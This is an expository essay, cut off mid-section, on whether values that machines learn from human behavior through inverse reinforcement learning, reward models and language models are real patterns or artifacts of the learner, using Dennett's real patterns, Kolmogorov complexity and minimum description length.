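# Are Values Learned from Human Behavior Objective Patterns or Artifacts of the Learner?

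## What does it mean for a machine to learn values from human behavior?

Value learning is a field of artificial intelligence research in which machines infer what people want, or which social rules they follow, from records of what people do, choose and write. Engineers use it because most goals are hard to specify. A programmer can state in one line of code that a parcel should arrive before noon, but nobody has found a similarly simple way to state that an assistant should be helpful without going along with a bad idea. Developers therefore collect examples of human judgment and have a program infer the goal from them.

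The values a program infers may reflect a pattern in human behavior that any competent observer would find. They may also depend partly on assumptions its designers built in, in which case a program with different assumptions would have inferred different values from the same people.

### Preferences, values and norms

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". The comparison belongs to the agent, so "Ana prefers tea to coffee" is a statement about Ana, whereas "tea is better than coffee" ranks the drinks without mentioning anyone.

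A value is broader than a preference. It is something that a person or group treats as worth pursuing or protecting, such as honesty or a quiet street, and one value can lie behind many preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of a value and can serve as a proxy for it, but is a poor final target. The evidence can also be misleading. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the preferences people reveal in their choices from those they would have if they were rational and well informed. For example, a video service that treats every extra hour of watching as a sign of what viewers want will count compulsive viewing as a preference. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman et al., 2025) lists this problem among the drawbacks of modeling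 values as preferences.

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a norm as a social rule, written or unwritten, about how people may, should or must not behave in a given situation. Examples include bans on theft and rules about how close to stand to someone during a conversation. A norm belongs to a community, and a person can know and obey it while disliking it. When researchers speak of the values a machine has learned, they often include such norms.

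### From actions to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score for each, and adjusts itself to score higher. The rule that assigns the scores is called the reward function, and what the program does in each situation is called its policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behavior of a person or animal and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

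In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) considered the case where the observed behavior is optimal for whoever is acting. Even then, a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell added a sensible rule of thumb of their own, one not derived from the behavior. It favors the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

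The method now works at large scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that infers how travelers trade off time, distance, road type and other factors from the trips they took, on a road network with about 200 million states. The system assigns a provisional reward to each stretch of road, computes the routes a traveler with those rewards would take, and adjusts the rewards to bring those routes closer to the real trips. The learned rewards improved route accuracy by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers, though the global model matched a driver's exact route in slightly under half of cases. The Google researchers note that several reward functions can produce the same trips, and that such methods get a unique answer only by imposing extra constraints.

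Engineers also apply the idea to language models. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a simple classifier to tell model answers from expert demonstrations, then used its score for how expert an answer looked as the reward. The classifier's only inputs were eight features of each answer: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, length, and mix of topics. Rewards fitted separately for adult and child audiences improved a model already trained on the demonstrations, raising its win rate against the original model from 79.0% to 85.8%. But a quality missing from the eight features could not affect the reward, even if it was common in the demonstrations. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations in the main experiments came from another language model, GPT-5.1, so the link to human values was indirect.

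### From comparisons to a reward model

People often cannot produce a good answer but can say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, uses this ability. A language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks one. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers (the early InstructGPT recipe used about 33,000 requests at this stage). They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

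To get from picks to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail. Each answer has a hidden strength r, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that judges will choose A about 73 times in 100. During training, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's actual choice. That penalty is about 0.31 if the judge picked A and about 1.31 if the judge picked B. After a B choice, training adjusts the network's parameters to bring the scores closer together or reverse their order.

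The formula assumes that each answer has a single strength and that disagreement between judges is noise around it. Suppose instead that 60 raters in 100 firmly prefer A and the other 40 just as firmly prefer B. The best-fitting scores put A ahead by about 0.41, because σ(0.41) is 0.6, but no rater has that mild preference. For this reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rejects the idea that pooled comparisons recover a neutral "human preference" and argues that the single score also reflects how developers sampled the comparisons and which formula they fitted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats a reward model as a proxy, not an instrument that measures something absolute.

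### From text to a picture of what people approve of

A language model begins as a base model, a network trained to predict the next word in a large body of text. That text includes praise, complaints, advice and gossip, so a network that predicts it well learns a lot about what people find acceptable, even though it isn't trained to fit a reward function.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict people's judgments of social appropriateness. The study combined 37 behaviors with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview, and used appropriateness ratings from 0 to 9 by 555 people in the United States. The language model GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation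 in the averages and were closer to them than any single participant's ratings were. Three later models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each predicted the averages more accurately than at least 96% of participants.

The comparison was not quite even, because the models had to guess the average rating while the participants gave their own opinions. A participant who honestly reported unusual views would count as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison because they think people rating appropriateness are mostly estimating a shared standard. That is plausible for belching in church but less so for flirting in a bar. Whether or not the comparison was fair, the models had learned a great deal about American norms from text.

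A model's picture of what people approve of is also distinct from what the model would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates the two by presenting a dilemma about whether to report someone and asking separately whether reporting is morally right, whether people do report, and whether the model itself would. The answers can differ, so a claim about a language model's "values" is unclear unless it specifies which question it concerns.

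### Inductive bias

At least two rules produce the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. One doubles each number, so the next is 32. The other gives the largest number of pieces a disc can be cut into by straight lines joining every pair of points on its edge, as points are added one at a time. One point leaves a single piece, and two, three, four and five points give 2, 4, 8 and 16, but six points give 31. Both rules fit all five numbers exactly, so the numbers alone don't determine whether 32 or 31 comes next. Philosophers call this underdetermination by data. Most people say 32 anyway, and whatever makes a learner favor one generalization over others that fit the same data is its inductive bias.

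Every learner needs an inductive bias, a preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well, and this can be proved by counting. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) imagine an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. The natural guess is that every number goes to itself. But 19^16 functions agree with the three observations, and for each of the 19 possible answers, 19^15 of them give that answer at 0. A learner that regards all these functions as equally likely therefore gives each answer a 1 in 19 chance, the same as before it saw any data.

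Experience does not remove the need for prior assumptions. A learner might favor the kinds of rule that worked on earlier problems, but applying that experience to a new problem is itself a generalization, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to it. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, similarly concludes from the philosophy of induction that a learner has no neutral starting point from which to read off the patterns in its data.

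An inductive bias can be well founded, so relying on one does not make everything learned an invention. Sterkenburg gives the case of a chemist who finds that one sample of a salt has a certain crystal form and concludes that other samples have it too. The chemist has good reason to rely on a principle about crystals that the sample could not supply. In value learning, the corresponding assumptions include the list of features that a reward may depend on, the Bradley-Terry formula, and the base model from which developers build a reward model. Researchers can investigate how much the learned values would change under other reasonable assumptions, but the question is still open.

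### Three meanings of "objective"

Someone who asks whether learned values are objective may be asking any of three questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

One question is whether a learned value depends on the learner. A way to test this is to keep the human behavior fixed, replace the machine, and see whether the result changes. A value is observer-independent if it would be the same whoever described it, regardless of their language, interests or computing power.

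Another question is whether different learners agree. Agreement is some evidence that the values they learn don't depend on the learner, but learners with the same bias can make the same mistakes. All four models that Strimling and colleagues tested overrated the appropriateness of kissing at the movies. Their estimates ranged from 6.11 to 7.53, while the human average was 4.57. If the researchers had compared the models only with one another, they would have seen something close to a consensus.

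The remaining question is whether the value is morally correct. Even if every machine correctly concluded that a community approves of dueling, that would not make dueling right. The word "subjective" can cause similar confusion. Ana's preference for tea is subjective in the sense that it is hers, but her having it may still be a fact that any observer can confirm.

The question here is whether learned values depend on the learner and whether different learners agree on them. Comparing machines with one another cannot settle whether those values are morally correct, which is a question for ethics.

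### What counts as an artifact of the learner

An artifact of the learner is a feature of a learned value that changes when the learner changes, even though the data and the predictive success stay the same. Both conditions are needed to rule out other explanations. If one machine predicts people worse than another, their learned values may differ because of ordinary error, and if the machines studied different people, the values may reflect a real difference between those people.

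In the Bradley-Terry model, the absolute level of the scores is a harmless artifact of the learner. Adding 10 to every score leaves each predicted probability unchanged, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Whether an answer scores 2 or 12 therefore depends on the training run rather than on the human comparisons, so a positive score doesn't show that people approve of the answer.

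In other cases, the learner's features affect the advice it would give. Suppose a commuter takes the coast road every morning although the inland highway is faster. A learner whose features include scenery infers that she enjoys the view. A learner that has a feature for road type but none for scenery infers that she dislikes highways. Both predict her route perfectly, but they would give her opposite advice if a scenic highway opened. Her choice then could show which inference is right. It is harder to rule out that she only wants to arrive quickly and wrongly believes the coast road is faster, because behavior alone cannot separate what people want from how well they pursue it, as a theorem on inferring rewards shows.

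Accurate prediction therefore cannot by itself rule out an artifact. A high score shows that a learner has captured something in the behavior, but not that every part of its internal account corresponds to something there. High average accuracy can also hide large errors on particular items. Human raters gave writing at a job interview a middling 4.94. In Strimling and colleagues' figures, Claude Sonnet 4's estimate was about 1.25 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was about 8, yet both models were more accurate overall than nearly every participant. Claude's estimates also clustered at a few values, such as 3.25 and 6.75, which seems to reflect the model rather than American manners. These differences don't prove that the learner creates the patterns, since the two developers did not train on identical text and the models were not equally accurate. A proper test would hold the data fixed and vary only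 the learner. It would also need a standard besides accuracy for deciding whether a pattern is really in the data. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing them item by item.

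## When does a pattern in data count as real?

Dennett's proposal began as an answer to whether beliefs and desires are real. Many philosophers held that they must either exist as viruses do or be figments that brain science will one day replace. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defended a milder realism by comparing beliefs to centers of gravity. A center of gravity is only a mathematical point, but physicists take it seriously because it helps them predict how things move. The center of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett ever lost is equally well defined, but it doesn't help anyone predict anything. To explain why some abstractions deserve to be called real, Dennett started with patterns much simpler than beliefs.

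### Six frames of dots

Dennett had a program print six pictures, which he called frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Along each row, the program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, to form five black bars, a pattern Dennett named "bar code". The program also added random noise, from 1% in frame D to 50% in frame F. The bars in frame D are nearly perfect, and nobody can see any in frame F.

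To decide where bar code is really present, Dennett asked how many bits it takes to send a frame to someone else. The crudest method, the bit map, lists every dot in order as black or white and takes 900 bits for any frame, patterned or not. For frame D, a sender can use fewer bits by describing bar code and then listing the exceptions. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

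The savings are easy to work out if noise is the chance that the program flips a dot. An ideal code spends −log₂ p bits on an event of probability p. At 1% noise, each flipped dot costs about 6.6 bits and each unflipped dot about 0.015. A typical frame has nine flipped dots, which cost about 60 bits, and 891 unflipped ones, which cost about 13, so the exceptions take 73 bits in all. For any noise rate p the formula is:

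bits for exceptions = 900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

The sender must also state the bar-code rule. The table uses an assumed length of 40 bits for the rule, though the exact length depends on the language the sender uses.

| Frame | Noise | Expected flipped dots | Bits for exceptions | Total with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 113 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 462 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 770 |
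| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 863 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 940 |

Whether a pattern is real depends on whether it shortens the description of the data, not on how the data came about. Bar code is therefore a real pattern in frames A to E but not in F, even though the same program made all six. Dennett accepted this result because he thought the phrase "indiscernible pattern" came close to contradicting itself.

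The words "whether or not anyone can concoct it" matter even in this simple case. Dennett's sample description lists the flipped dots by number, which works well for frame D. But identifying one dot among 900 takes almost 10 bits, so listing the 225 exceptions in frame A would take more than 2,200 bits, far more than the 900 in the bit map. Someone who knew only that code would wrongly conclude that frame A has no pattern.

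Dennett argued that a sender can't cheat by giving each frame a name and transmitting just "F", because the naming system must cover every possible frame. There are 2^900 of them, so the longest names need about 900 bits. The same kind of counting shows that patterns are rare. Fewer than 2^890 descriptions are shorter than 890 bits, so fewer than one frame in a thousand can be compressed by more than 10 bits.

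The criterion also sets a sharp cutoff. Petersen (2013), in *Toward an Algorithmic Metaphysics*, applied it to an imaginary world made of a ring of cells and noted that one extra bit of noise can decide whether an object exists there. With a 40-bit rule, bar code stops being real in a 900-dot frame at about 38% noise. But the cutoff depends on the amount of data, so a faint regularity can fail the test in a small sample and pass it in a large one from the same source. At 45% noise, bar code saves between 6 and 7 bits in a 900-dot frame, fewer than the 40 needed to state the rule. In a frame a hundred times larger, it would save about 650 bits, and the rule would be hardly any longer.

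### Kolmogorov complexity and minimum description length

Dennett took the link between patterns and short descriptions from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory. The theory's central quantity is Kolmogorov complexity. For a string S, it is written K(S) and is the length of the shortest program in a chosen reference language that outputs S.

Suñé and Martínez (2021), in *Real patterns and indispensability*, compare the results of a million fair coin tosses with a string that repeats "01" half a million times. A program that outputs the tosses must contain nearly all of them, but a short loop can output the repeating string. Chaitin called a string random if no program much shorter than the string itself can produce it. High Kolmogorov complexity is therefore a sign of randomness, not rich organization, as *On Principles of Emergent Organization*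 (2023) points out.

No procedure can compute K(S) for every string. A compression program can prove that a file has a pattern by shortening it, but failing to shorten it doesn't prove that the file has none. Dennett's noise is an example, because computers produce "random" numbers with a short routine that anyone can rerun from the same starting number. A program made of the bar-code rule, that routine and the starting number could reproduce an enormous frame with 50% noise, and would take far fewer bits than the bit map. The frame would look random to everyone but still have a pattern, although that pattern would be in the arithmetic that generated the noise.

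Minimum description length is a practical substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. Instead of searching all possible programs, a researcher compares a list of candidate models and picks the one with the smallest total:

description length = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to state the data, including exceptions, once the model is known. Together they form a two-part code. For frame D, the model "each dot is black with probability 5/9" takes few bits to state but leaves about 892 bits for the data. The bar code model takes 40 bits and leaves 73 for the data. Adding the nine flipped dots to the rule would remove the exceptions but lengthen the rule by about as many bits, so memorizing the data gains nothing.

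The number of bits needed to describe a neural network is harder to determine, because a network may store its parameters far more precisely than its behavior requires. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) extended minimum description length to neural networks and tested the extension on Pythia, a family of open language models. They compressed the models in several ways, such as storing each parameter less precisely. How far a model could be compressed correlated closely with its local learning coefficient, an estimate of complexity that is low when many nearby parameter settings work about equally well.

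### From gliders to beliefs

Dennett used the Game of Life, a grid invented by the mathematician John Conway, to extend his argument from dots to minds. Each cell is on or off, and one rule updates the whole grid at every step. A cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three neighbors on will be on at the next step, and every other cell will be off.

Anyone who applies the rule of Conway's Game of Life cell by cell can predict the grid's future perfectly, but some patterns can be predicted with less work. A glider is a group of five "on" cells that reappears one step further along the diagonal every four ticks. An observer who knows this can predict where a glider will be a thousand ticks later without updating a single cell. The prediction has a slight chance of being wrong, because other "on" cells in the glider's path can destroy it.

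Gliders and similar objects can also serve as the parts of a general-purpose computer, which would take up roughly ten trillion cells. Dennett imagined such a computer playing chess against itself. An observer could follow the cells, treat the arrangement as a computer and follow its program, or treat it as a chess player that knows the position and wants checkmate. Dennett called the last method the intentional stance, in which an observer predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The observer can then work out White's best move instead of updating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

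Dennett thought that people save effort by predicting one another from beliefs and desires instead of physics. Anyone can foresee that a person will duck when a brick flies at them, but nobody could work this out by tracing photons to the eye and signals through the nerves. In his view, beliefs and desires are real because describing people in terms of them picks up a pattern that makes such predictions possible. By the same reasoning, a preference could be a real pattern in someone's choices.

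The saving in the chess case differs somewhat from the saving in the frames. The starting arrangement and the rule already give a short, exact description of a Life grid's complete history. Talk of chess moves does little to shorten that description, but it spares the observer a vast amount of computing by ignoring most of what the cells do. Dennett spoke of compression in both cases, but a short, exact description can take much longer to use than an incomplete one.

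### Projection and indispensability

The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross tightened Dennett's criterion in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. They required a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about unobserved cases, and indispensable, meaning that a description of the world without it would be incomplete. They also replaced program length with logical depth, the number of steps the shortest program takes to produce its output, so that the definition accounts for computing time.

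Requiring a pattern to project to new cases guards against coincidences. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse gave the Santa Fe Institute an example in 2021. Researchers had put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found a signal that correlated with thinking about other people's perspectives. The next dead salmon scanned would presumably not show the same signal.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that neither prediction nor short description can separate real patterns from spurious ones, because any dataset equals any pattern plus a suitable remainder. McAllister argues that if a pattern fits new data worse than old data, that only changes the estimate of its noise, and any cutoff for acceptable noise is arbitrary. But Dennett's criterion supplies a cutoff that nobody has to choose, since a pattern counts as real only if describing the data with it takes fewer bits than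 listing the data directly. Frame D can be described as a checkerboard with exceptions, but about half the dots would be exceptions, so the description would take 900 bits plus the checkerboard rule, which is no shorter than listing the dots.

McAllister has a better argument about causes. When a real cause leaves a pattern in some data, an experimenter can alter the other causes until noise hides that pattern and a spurious one compresses the data better. Frame F shows that this can happen, and Dennett was willing to say that the bar code pattern is absent there. McAllister wants real patterns to be evidence of the structures that produced the data, whereas Dennett's test concerns only the data. A pattern in human choices could therefore pass Dennett's test without revealing what caused the choices.

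Suñé and Martínez accept the aim of indispensability but find a flaw in how Ladyman and Ross defined it. Their argument uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(D | P), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data D when given P as input. P carries information about D if K(D | P) is smaller than K(D), the length of the shortest program that outputs D without P. In their simplified version of the Ladyman and Ross definition, P is real if it carries information about some dataset D and no simpler string is enough to reconstruct all of D.

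The counterexample starts with three random strings of 200 megabytes each, A1, A2 and A3. Joined, they form a 600-megabyte string A, and the dataset D is two copies of A. The shortest program for D is about 600 megabytes long, because it must contain A once. With A1 as input, the program shrinks to about 400 megabytes, so A1 is a genuine pattern in D. Another string, Q, is A1 followed by 200 megabytes of unrelated random digits. Q carries the same information about D as A1 does, and no string simpler than Q can reconstruct all of D, so Q is real under the old definition, even though its second half provides no information about D.

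Suñé and Martínez therefore call a pattern Q dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that:

- K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P), so that Q adds nothing to what P already provides
- K(P) < K(Q), so that P is simpler

A pattern is real if, for at least one dataset, it carries information and is not dispensable. The padded string now fails, because A1 is simpler and provides all the same information. The first half of A1 also counts as real, as does any other long stretch of A, because no simpler string carries the same information. Suñé and Martínez welcome such partial patterns because scientists study them all the time. Geneticists learn a great deal from stretches of DNA rich in one pair of bases, although knowing where those stretches are is not enough to reconstruct a genome.

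Anyone can also satisfy the definition trivially by writing out a random string twice and calling the result a dataset. The string then counts as a real pattern. Suñé and Martínez reply that the data must come from actual research, but they leave open what qualifies. Andersen, in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, thinks people who raise such perverse examples expect too much of a definition. In her view, scientists should use the methods of their field, not the bare definition, to decide which particular patterns deserve attention.

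In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman later offered a working test that is harder to cheat, which is whether independent kinds of evidence agree on an object. Scientists usually accept objects on this basis. The last doubters accepted atoms, for example, when very different experiments gave matching counts of them. Ladyman warns that the Game of Life is a misleading model for science because gliders show up in only one kind of data. A value inferred only from clicks would have the same weakness. It would have much better support if it also explained what people say and what they give up money for.

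### Are scientific models compressed data?

Millhouse (2021), in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, grants that data are compressible if and only if they contain a pattern, but questions how Dennett used this fact. Dennett noticed that high-level models are much simpler than low-level ones and concluded that high-level models are compressed versions of a system's fine-grained behavior. Millhouse argues that the way data scientists work complicates this conclusion. If a model is not compressed data, its simplicity does not guarantee a pattern in the fine-grained behavior.

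A short summary of data is not by itself a sign of a pattern, because any data can be summarized briefly by leaving out detail. Even a photograph of pure static has an average color. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume at a fixed temperature, is short partly because it leaves out the positions of the molecules. Nobody can recover those positions from the law, whereas a file compressor can restore the original file.

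A defender of Dennett can reply that the data should be the readings the law is about. Given a table of volumes and pressures, Boyle's law plus a list of small errors is shorter than the list of pressures alone and recovers every reading exactly, so it is a two-part code in the strict sense. But the law then describes a pattern in pressure readings, which someone chose to take, and its connection to the molecules needs a separate argument.

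Another reply is to replace compression with usefulness as the test. In *Everett and Structure*, Wallace (2001) states "Dennett's criterion" this way, so that a pattern is real if theories that include it explain well and predict reliably. This test fits Boyle's law and the chess player without counting bits. But it lacks the exact threshold that ruled out the checkerboard, and people with different purposes may find different theories useful.

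Millhouse himself wants to repair the approach. He proposed that if a system really has a pattern, a short program should be enough to translate the system's states into the states of a model of it. If the translation needs a long list of special cases, the interpreter probably put the pattern there. In an interview for the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), he still defended the broader idea that information theory can explain how we learn about reality from imperfect and idealized models.

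Models that output probabilities are the easiest case for the defender. Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* (2026) describes language models as lossy compressions that reduce tens of terabytes of text to gigabytes and can reproduce it only approximately. But a sender and receiver who share such a model can also use it to compress text without loss, encoding each word in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that word.

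Reward models compress data in the same way. When the Bradley-Terry formula gives answer A a 73% chance of winning and judges do pick A 73 times in 100, a code based on that prediction uses an average of 0.84 bits per pick, compared with 1 bit for recording the pick directly. This saves about 16,000 bits over 100,000 such comparisons, so the judges' picks contain a pattern by Dennett's standard.

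But describing a network with billions of parameters takes far more than 16,000 bits. The reward model compresses the comparisons only if the sender and receiver already share the base model, so that the message has to describe only what the comparisons added. The relevant quantity is then the conditional complexity K(D | T), where T is the base model. Developers who start from a different base model have a different T, so the shortest description of the same human choices may also be different.

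## Does it depend on the observer which patterns are real?

Two developers with different base models could describe the same human choices differently, and both descriptions could pass Dennett's test. It is less clear whether the patterns themselves depend on the developers, because a pattern can exist in data even if an observer doesn't notice it or has no reason to use it.

Dennett used frames of dots to show that a pattern can be present without being visible to an observer. The pattern he called bar code is easy to see in rows of black and white dots. If the same 900 bits are split into groups of four and each group is written as one symbol, the bars disappear, because bars ten dots wide don't line up with groups of four. The data are the same, and their shortest description changes by only the few bits needed for the conversion. What people see also depends on their knowledge. Expert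 chess players can take in a position from a real game at a glance but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random, while novices find both boards equally hard to remember. Dennett thought that creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that people miss, and that those patterns would have been there all along.

### Two bettors and one series of dots

In one of Dennett's examples, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on the bar code pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong, as in frame E, where the noise is 33%. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and his much more complicated rule is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown tells Jones that the bar code pattern is a mere appearance. Jones answers that he would be broke if it were an illusion.

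Some made-up stakes show why Jones has a point. If every bet is for a dollar at even odds, Jones gains $34 per hundred bets and Brown gains $90. But if Brown's calculations take three times as long, Jones can place 300 bets while Brown places 100, and gain $102.

Description length gives a different comparison. Jones's description takes 863 bits in a 900-dot frame, the total for frame E. Brown's exceptions take 258 bits, so if his rule takes 400 bits to state, his total is 658. Both totals are then under 900 bits, so both patterns are real, and Brown's description is shorter. If Brown's rule took 700 bits, his total would be 958, and his pattern would not count as real in that frame. In a frame ten times larger, the same rule would pass easily, with a total of about 3,280 bits against 8,270 for Jones.

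None of these totals depends on what Jones or Brown thinks. But the totals don't determine which rule Jones should use, because that depends on how fast he must decide, how serious an error would be for him and how much effort he can spare. Dennett thought that evolution and culture settled most such choices long ago by shaping people's senses and everyday concepts. Scientists and engineers also make such choices, for instance when engineers use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's because it is easier and nearly as accurate.

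### Rival readings of Ella

Dennett then applied the example to minds. The philosopher W. V. Quine had argued that two manuals for translating a foreign language could both fit everything its speakers do and still disagree, and that no fact would make one right and the other wrong. The philosopher Donald Davidson extended this indeterminacy to the interpretation of beliefs and desires. Davidson and Dennett both accepted the indeterminacy but disagreed about how much it matters.

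Davidson thought this dependence on the observer was almost trivial. On his view, two good interpretations of a person describe the same facts in different units, just as 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius describe the same air temperature. The two readings don't contradict each other, and having two scales doesn't make temperature unreal. A formula converts every reading on one scale into a reading on the other, so the warmer of two days is the same on both scales.

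Dennett thought the comparison was flawed, because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions, which no conversion formula can reconcile. In his example, Brown and Jones each attribute a set of beliefs and desires to a woman named Ella. Their accounts are broadly similar but differ in some details, and on one occasion Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't.

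Dennett denied that Brown would have the better account just because Ella killed herself. Both men expected to be wrong sometimes, and Brown was wrong about whether Ella would order steak or lobster. In the last moments before her death, the evidence would favor Brown, but it would consist of physical details that both men had agreed to ignore in return for simpler predictions. If each man is right in some of the cases where they disagree, and those cases follow no pattern that either could use to improve his account, then Dennett saw no deeper fact that could make one account correct. Both patterns would be equally real, and the observer could choose either.

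This doesn't make every interpretation acceptable. Someone might insist that Ella never believed the gun was loaded, explaining that she mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil, then explaining that mistake by some fantasy she had, and so on. Dennett thought an interpretation that needed such excuses was simply wrong.

A numerical version of the stalemate suggests that observers can do better by combining two accounts than by choosing one. Suppose Brown and Jones answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about what Ella will do. Both are wrong on 40 of them, Brown alone is wrong on another 60, and Jones alone is wrong on a different 60. Correcting either one's 100 errors takes about 469 bits, so if their accounts are equally long, description length gives no reason to prefer one over the other. But a third observer who knows both accounts can also use the pattern of their disagreements.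 Brown and Jones are right about 95% of the time on the 880 questions where they agree, and each is right half the time on the other 120. Using this pattern, the third observer can encode the correct answers in about 355 bits. The combination therefore gives a shorter description if adding the second account to the first takes fewer than about 114 bits.

If asked whether Ella will kill herself, the third observer would give even odds, which is a reason to check on her. Description length alone would not give us that reason, because a wrong prediction about suicide counts the same as a wrong prediction about lobster. How bad each error is depends on what the observer cares about.

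Davidson's comparison works when two accounts make the same predictions because one restates the other. Dennett's example covers accounts that make different predictions. Other accounts predict exactly the same actions but attribute opposite desires to the person. They do this by combining different reward functions with different planners, the processes that turn a reward function into behavior. Choosing the shortest account is a natural way to decide among them, but an account's length depends on the language it is written in.

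### Changing the reference language

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, compares three models of the string 0110111001101110. Repeating "01" eight times takes 12 bits, 2 for the repeated part and 10 for the errors, at one bit per error. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits plus 2 for errors, and copying out the string takes 16, so the second model is the shortest at 10 bits. But the string is exactly "01101110" written twice, which takes 8 bits and leaves no errors, so the data contain a better pattern than any of the three candidates. For simplicity, Gładziejewski leaves out the length of the instruction "repeat". That instruction might take 3 bits in one programming language and 30 in another, and at 30 bits none of these patterns would give a shorter description than copying the string.

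A result called the invariance theorem limits how much the language can matter. For any two general-purpose languages, 1 and 2, there is a constant C such that for every string x:

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

K₁(x) and K₂(x) are the lengths of the shortest programs for x in the two languages. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that C depends on the two languages but not on x. The proof starts with the shortest program for x in language 2 and puts in front of it a translator, written in language 1, that can run any program in language 2. The result is a program in language 1 that outputs x. It is longer than the original only by the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction. A lecture on the course site Complexity Explorer compares the translator to the software that lets one Java program run on many kinds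 of computer.

Whether C matters depends on how much data there is. The table compares an assumed C of 10,000 bits with the number of bits the bar code saves at 10% noise.

| Dots | Bits saved by bar code | Constant relative to the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 438 | 23 times as large |
| 90,000 | 47,750 | 21% |
| 9,000,000 | 4.8 million | 0.2% |

With nine million dots, bar code would remain a real pattern however we switched between these languages, but the theorem does not guarantee this with only 900 dots.

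One can even design a language in which pure noise has a short description. Let a program that begins with 0 print a particular noisy frame, F, and let the computer treat anything after an initial 1 as a program in an ordinary language. F now takes one bit, and everything else takes one bit more than before. Dennett objected to naming frames because a system of names must cover all possible frames, but this language does cover them. Its flaw is that someone had to see F before designing it. In any language that people choose before the data arrive, hardly any frames can be compressed by much, so compressing one substantially would be strong evidence of a pattern. A learner's built-in assumptions deserve similar suspicion if its designers chose them after studying the behavior.

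More data can also decide between two closely matched rules, provided they predict differently. If one rule errs on 10% of choices and another on 10.1%, the better rule shortens the description by about 0.003 bits per choice. Changing the language can shift the gap between two descriptions by up to twice the constant, here 20,000 bits, so it takes more than six million choices before the better rule is sure to give the shorter description in both languages.

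More data can't help us choose between two rules that make identical predictions. Rule A might take 300 bits to write in one language and rule B 340, while in another language A takes 420 and B takes 350. Both rules require the same list of exceptions, so more data never changes the difference in their total length, and which rule is simpler depends on the choice of language.

### Observers with limited computing power

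Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, but real observers have limited time. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages. The messages reveal the enemy's plans by Claude Shannon's standard measure of information, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them, but they are useless to anyone else.

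Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of models that an observer is able to use:

usable information from X about Y = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

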